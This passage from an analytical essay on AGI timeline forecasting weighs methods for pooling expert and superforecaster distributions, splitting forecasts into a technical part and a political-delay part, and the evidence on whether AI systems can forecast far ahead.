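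Combining whole distributions raises the same problem. Suppose both groups have a median of 2050 for AGI, but the superforecasters' 80% interval is 2045 to 2055 and the experts' is 2030 to 2070. If both distributions are bell curves, the experts give a 10% chance of AGI before 2030, and the superforecasters give almost no chance. Real forecasts differ much less in width.

Pooling the distributions with equal weights gives a 5% chance of AGI before 2030. Averaging the percentiles gives an interval of 2037.5 to 2062.5 and a 2% chance. Applying the geometric method to the whole distributions lowers the chance to less than 0.01%. Equal-weight pooling preserves the experts' tail because it keeps at least half of the probability that either group assigns to any outcome. With the other methods, one group's narrow interval can greatly reduce the probability that the other group assigns to dates outside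 it.

Wide tails are probably justified in forecasts of AI progress, since all four XPT results landed in the upper half of both groups' distributions.

Averaging can also produce a date that is a poor basis for planning whichever group is right. The midpoint between 2027 and 2047 is 2037, but a planner who prepared for 2037 would be ten years late if the specialists are right. Sarma and colleagues advise governments to treat forecasts as scenarios to prepare for, including ones that seem unlikely, instead of optimising for a single estimate.

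### Should different people answer different parts?

A forecast of when AGI will arrive depends on when developers could build it if nobody held them back, and on how long regulation, politics or conflict might delay them. Under some definitions of AGI, it also depends on how quickly businesses would adopt it. One proposal is to give technical experts more weight on the first question and superforecasters more weight on the others.

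In *Expert forecasters estimate a 19% chance of deliberate pacing delaying TED-AI*, Oscar describes a panel of generalist forecasters from the Swift Centre, a forecasting organisation, commissioned by the funder Macroscopic Ventures. The panel gave a 19% chance that companies or governments would deliberately delay, by a year or more, AI that is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

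Oscar took the AI Futures Project's technical forecasts, which assume no further slowdown, and added a random delay drawn from the panel's answers. The delay averaged about eight months, with a median of about four. This moved the median arrival date seven to nine months later than in the technical forecasts alone.

This assumes that the chance of a delay doesn't depend on when AI would otherwise arrive, but the panel's answers suggest that it does. Four forecasters put the chance of a one-month delay mandated by the US government at 25% to 30%, and they tended to expect AI sooner than the four who put it at 55% to 70%. Oscar also thinks longer timelines would give governments more time to pass strong laws. If so, delays would be longest when AI would arrive late even without them, and the combined distribution should be wider than Oscar's.

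Skilled generalists also disagree about politics. The panel's members gave estimates from 17% to 80% for the chance that, if companies or governments delayed AI by a year, the delay would reach two years. They differed partly because they disagreed about how quickly China would catch up.

In *Forecasting alpha is running out*, Nardo (2026) gives a reason to take the social part more seriously. Nardo argues that people who forecast AI well did so mainly by extending technical trends, while politics, economics and culture will increasingly decide how AI goes. Forecasters can't use a graph of test scores to predict whether the United States and China will negotiate, or whether job losses will cause a populist backlash.

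The main evidence is Kokotajlo's *What 2026 Looks Like*, a scenario from 2021. It correctly predicted chatbots, models that reason by writing notes to themselves, and AI agents. It also predicted a surge of AI propaganda and an internet split along ideological lines, and neither happened on the scale expected. *AI 2027* has a similar weakness, since it predicted that China would bring its AI companies under central control by mid-2026. Nardo finds *AI 2027* less precise than the 2021 scenario, even though a team worked on it for months and it looked only two years ahead.

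The sample is small, and Nardo doesn't test whether superforecasters would have done better. They plausibly would have, because Kokotajlo expected more social change than occurred in most of these cases, and superforecasters are good at resisting predictions of dramatic change. But that habit will help only as long as politics changes slowly. If Nardo is right that AI is about to transform politics, superforecasters could underestimate the political response for the same reason they underestimated progress on the benchmarks.

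The record on adoption is mixed. Todd reports that most forecasters rightly expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now. But superforecasters underestimated AI companies' revenue, a fairly direct measure of how much people use AI. Even *AI 2027* predicted that the largest AI company would earn only $38 billion a year by September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion. In the XPT, superforecasters also expected too little spending on AI training, which depends on investors as much as on technology. So the case for giving superforecasters extra weight is reasonable on politics and regulation, but weaker on investment and adoption.

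Splitting the question also may not give superforecasters much influence over the overall forecast. In Oscar's example, the generalists control the whole political part but move the median by less than a year. Most of the gap between 2027 and 2047 comes from the technical part, where superforecasters have a weaker claim to deference. Politics could matter much more if AGI is still decades away, or if a disaster leads governments to impose a long pause.

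### Can AI forecasters help with distant questions?

AI systems now forecast ordinary questions about as well as the best people. In the latest season of Metaculus' tournament, ten Pro Forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots by an average of only 0.26 points per question, a difference far from statistically significant (p = 0.935; Wilson, 2026, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*). But the evidence that these systems can forecast far ahead is poor, so their forecasts don't settle the argument about AI timelines.

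Superforecasters' views on AI timelines are hard to weigh partly because they are hard to test. In *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows*, Wang, Wang and Deng (2026) avoid waiting for results by asking AI systems about events that have already happened. The systems forecast as if it were 1 July 2026 and can read only what was published before then. With search tools, the leading systems matched the market's forecasts on 54 questions from the prediction market Polymarket. But the chosen date has to fall after a model's training ends, or the answer may be in its training data. For a recent model, that leaves only months of events to ask about, so the method can't test a ten-year forecast.

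Researchers could get a longer window by training models only on old text. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026), which presents models trained on Polish from before 1918, describes several similar projects. One is Ranke-4B, a family of models whose training text ends at dates from 1913 to 1946. Researchers could ask the 1913 model about the 1920s and score its answers immediately. However, it has only 4 billion parameters, so a bad result would be weak evidence about today's much larger systems.

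*Prompting for Policy* (2025) compares AI with human experts on forecasts of European inflation, growth and unemployment, including long-range forecasts. For long-term inflation, AI was more accurate than the experts in almost none of the survey rounds. This is a narrow test of older systems, but it is a reason not to assume that success on short-range questions will carry over to long-range ones.

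Superforecasters may do worse on AI progress than on most other subjects. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) calls AI progress an anomaly because the best human and AI forecasters have both underestimated it every year. In summer 2026, they gave AI only a 5% chance of solving a Millennium Prize Problem that year, and it solved one a few months later.

AI forecasters and superforecasters may share a method as well as a mistake. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026), who works with an AI forecasting company, sees speed as AI's main advantage, because it can do a week of human research in half an hour and base almost every part of a forecast on historical base rates. That should help with forecasting elections, but people dispute whether past base rates are relevant to AGI. So if AI forecasters agree with superforecasters about timelines, their forecasts shouldn't count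 as a fully independent second opinion.

Superforecasters could be more useful for the social part of a split forecast, which involves estimating how a new law or a US–China agreement would change the date. Such questions are conditional, and Alexander reports that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year earlier. Researchers at the institute expect AI systems to improve gradually, but still consider the best superforecasters better at conditional questions. The researchers are testing causal forecasts with *Freeciv*, a computer strategy game in which they can reload a saved game, change one decision and see what happens.
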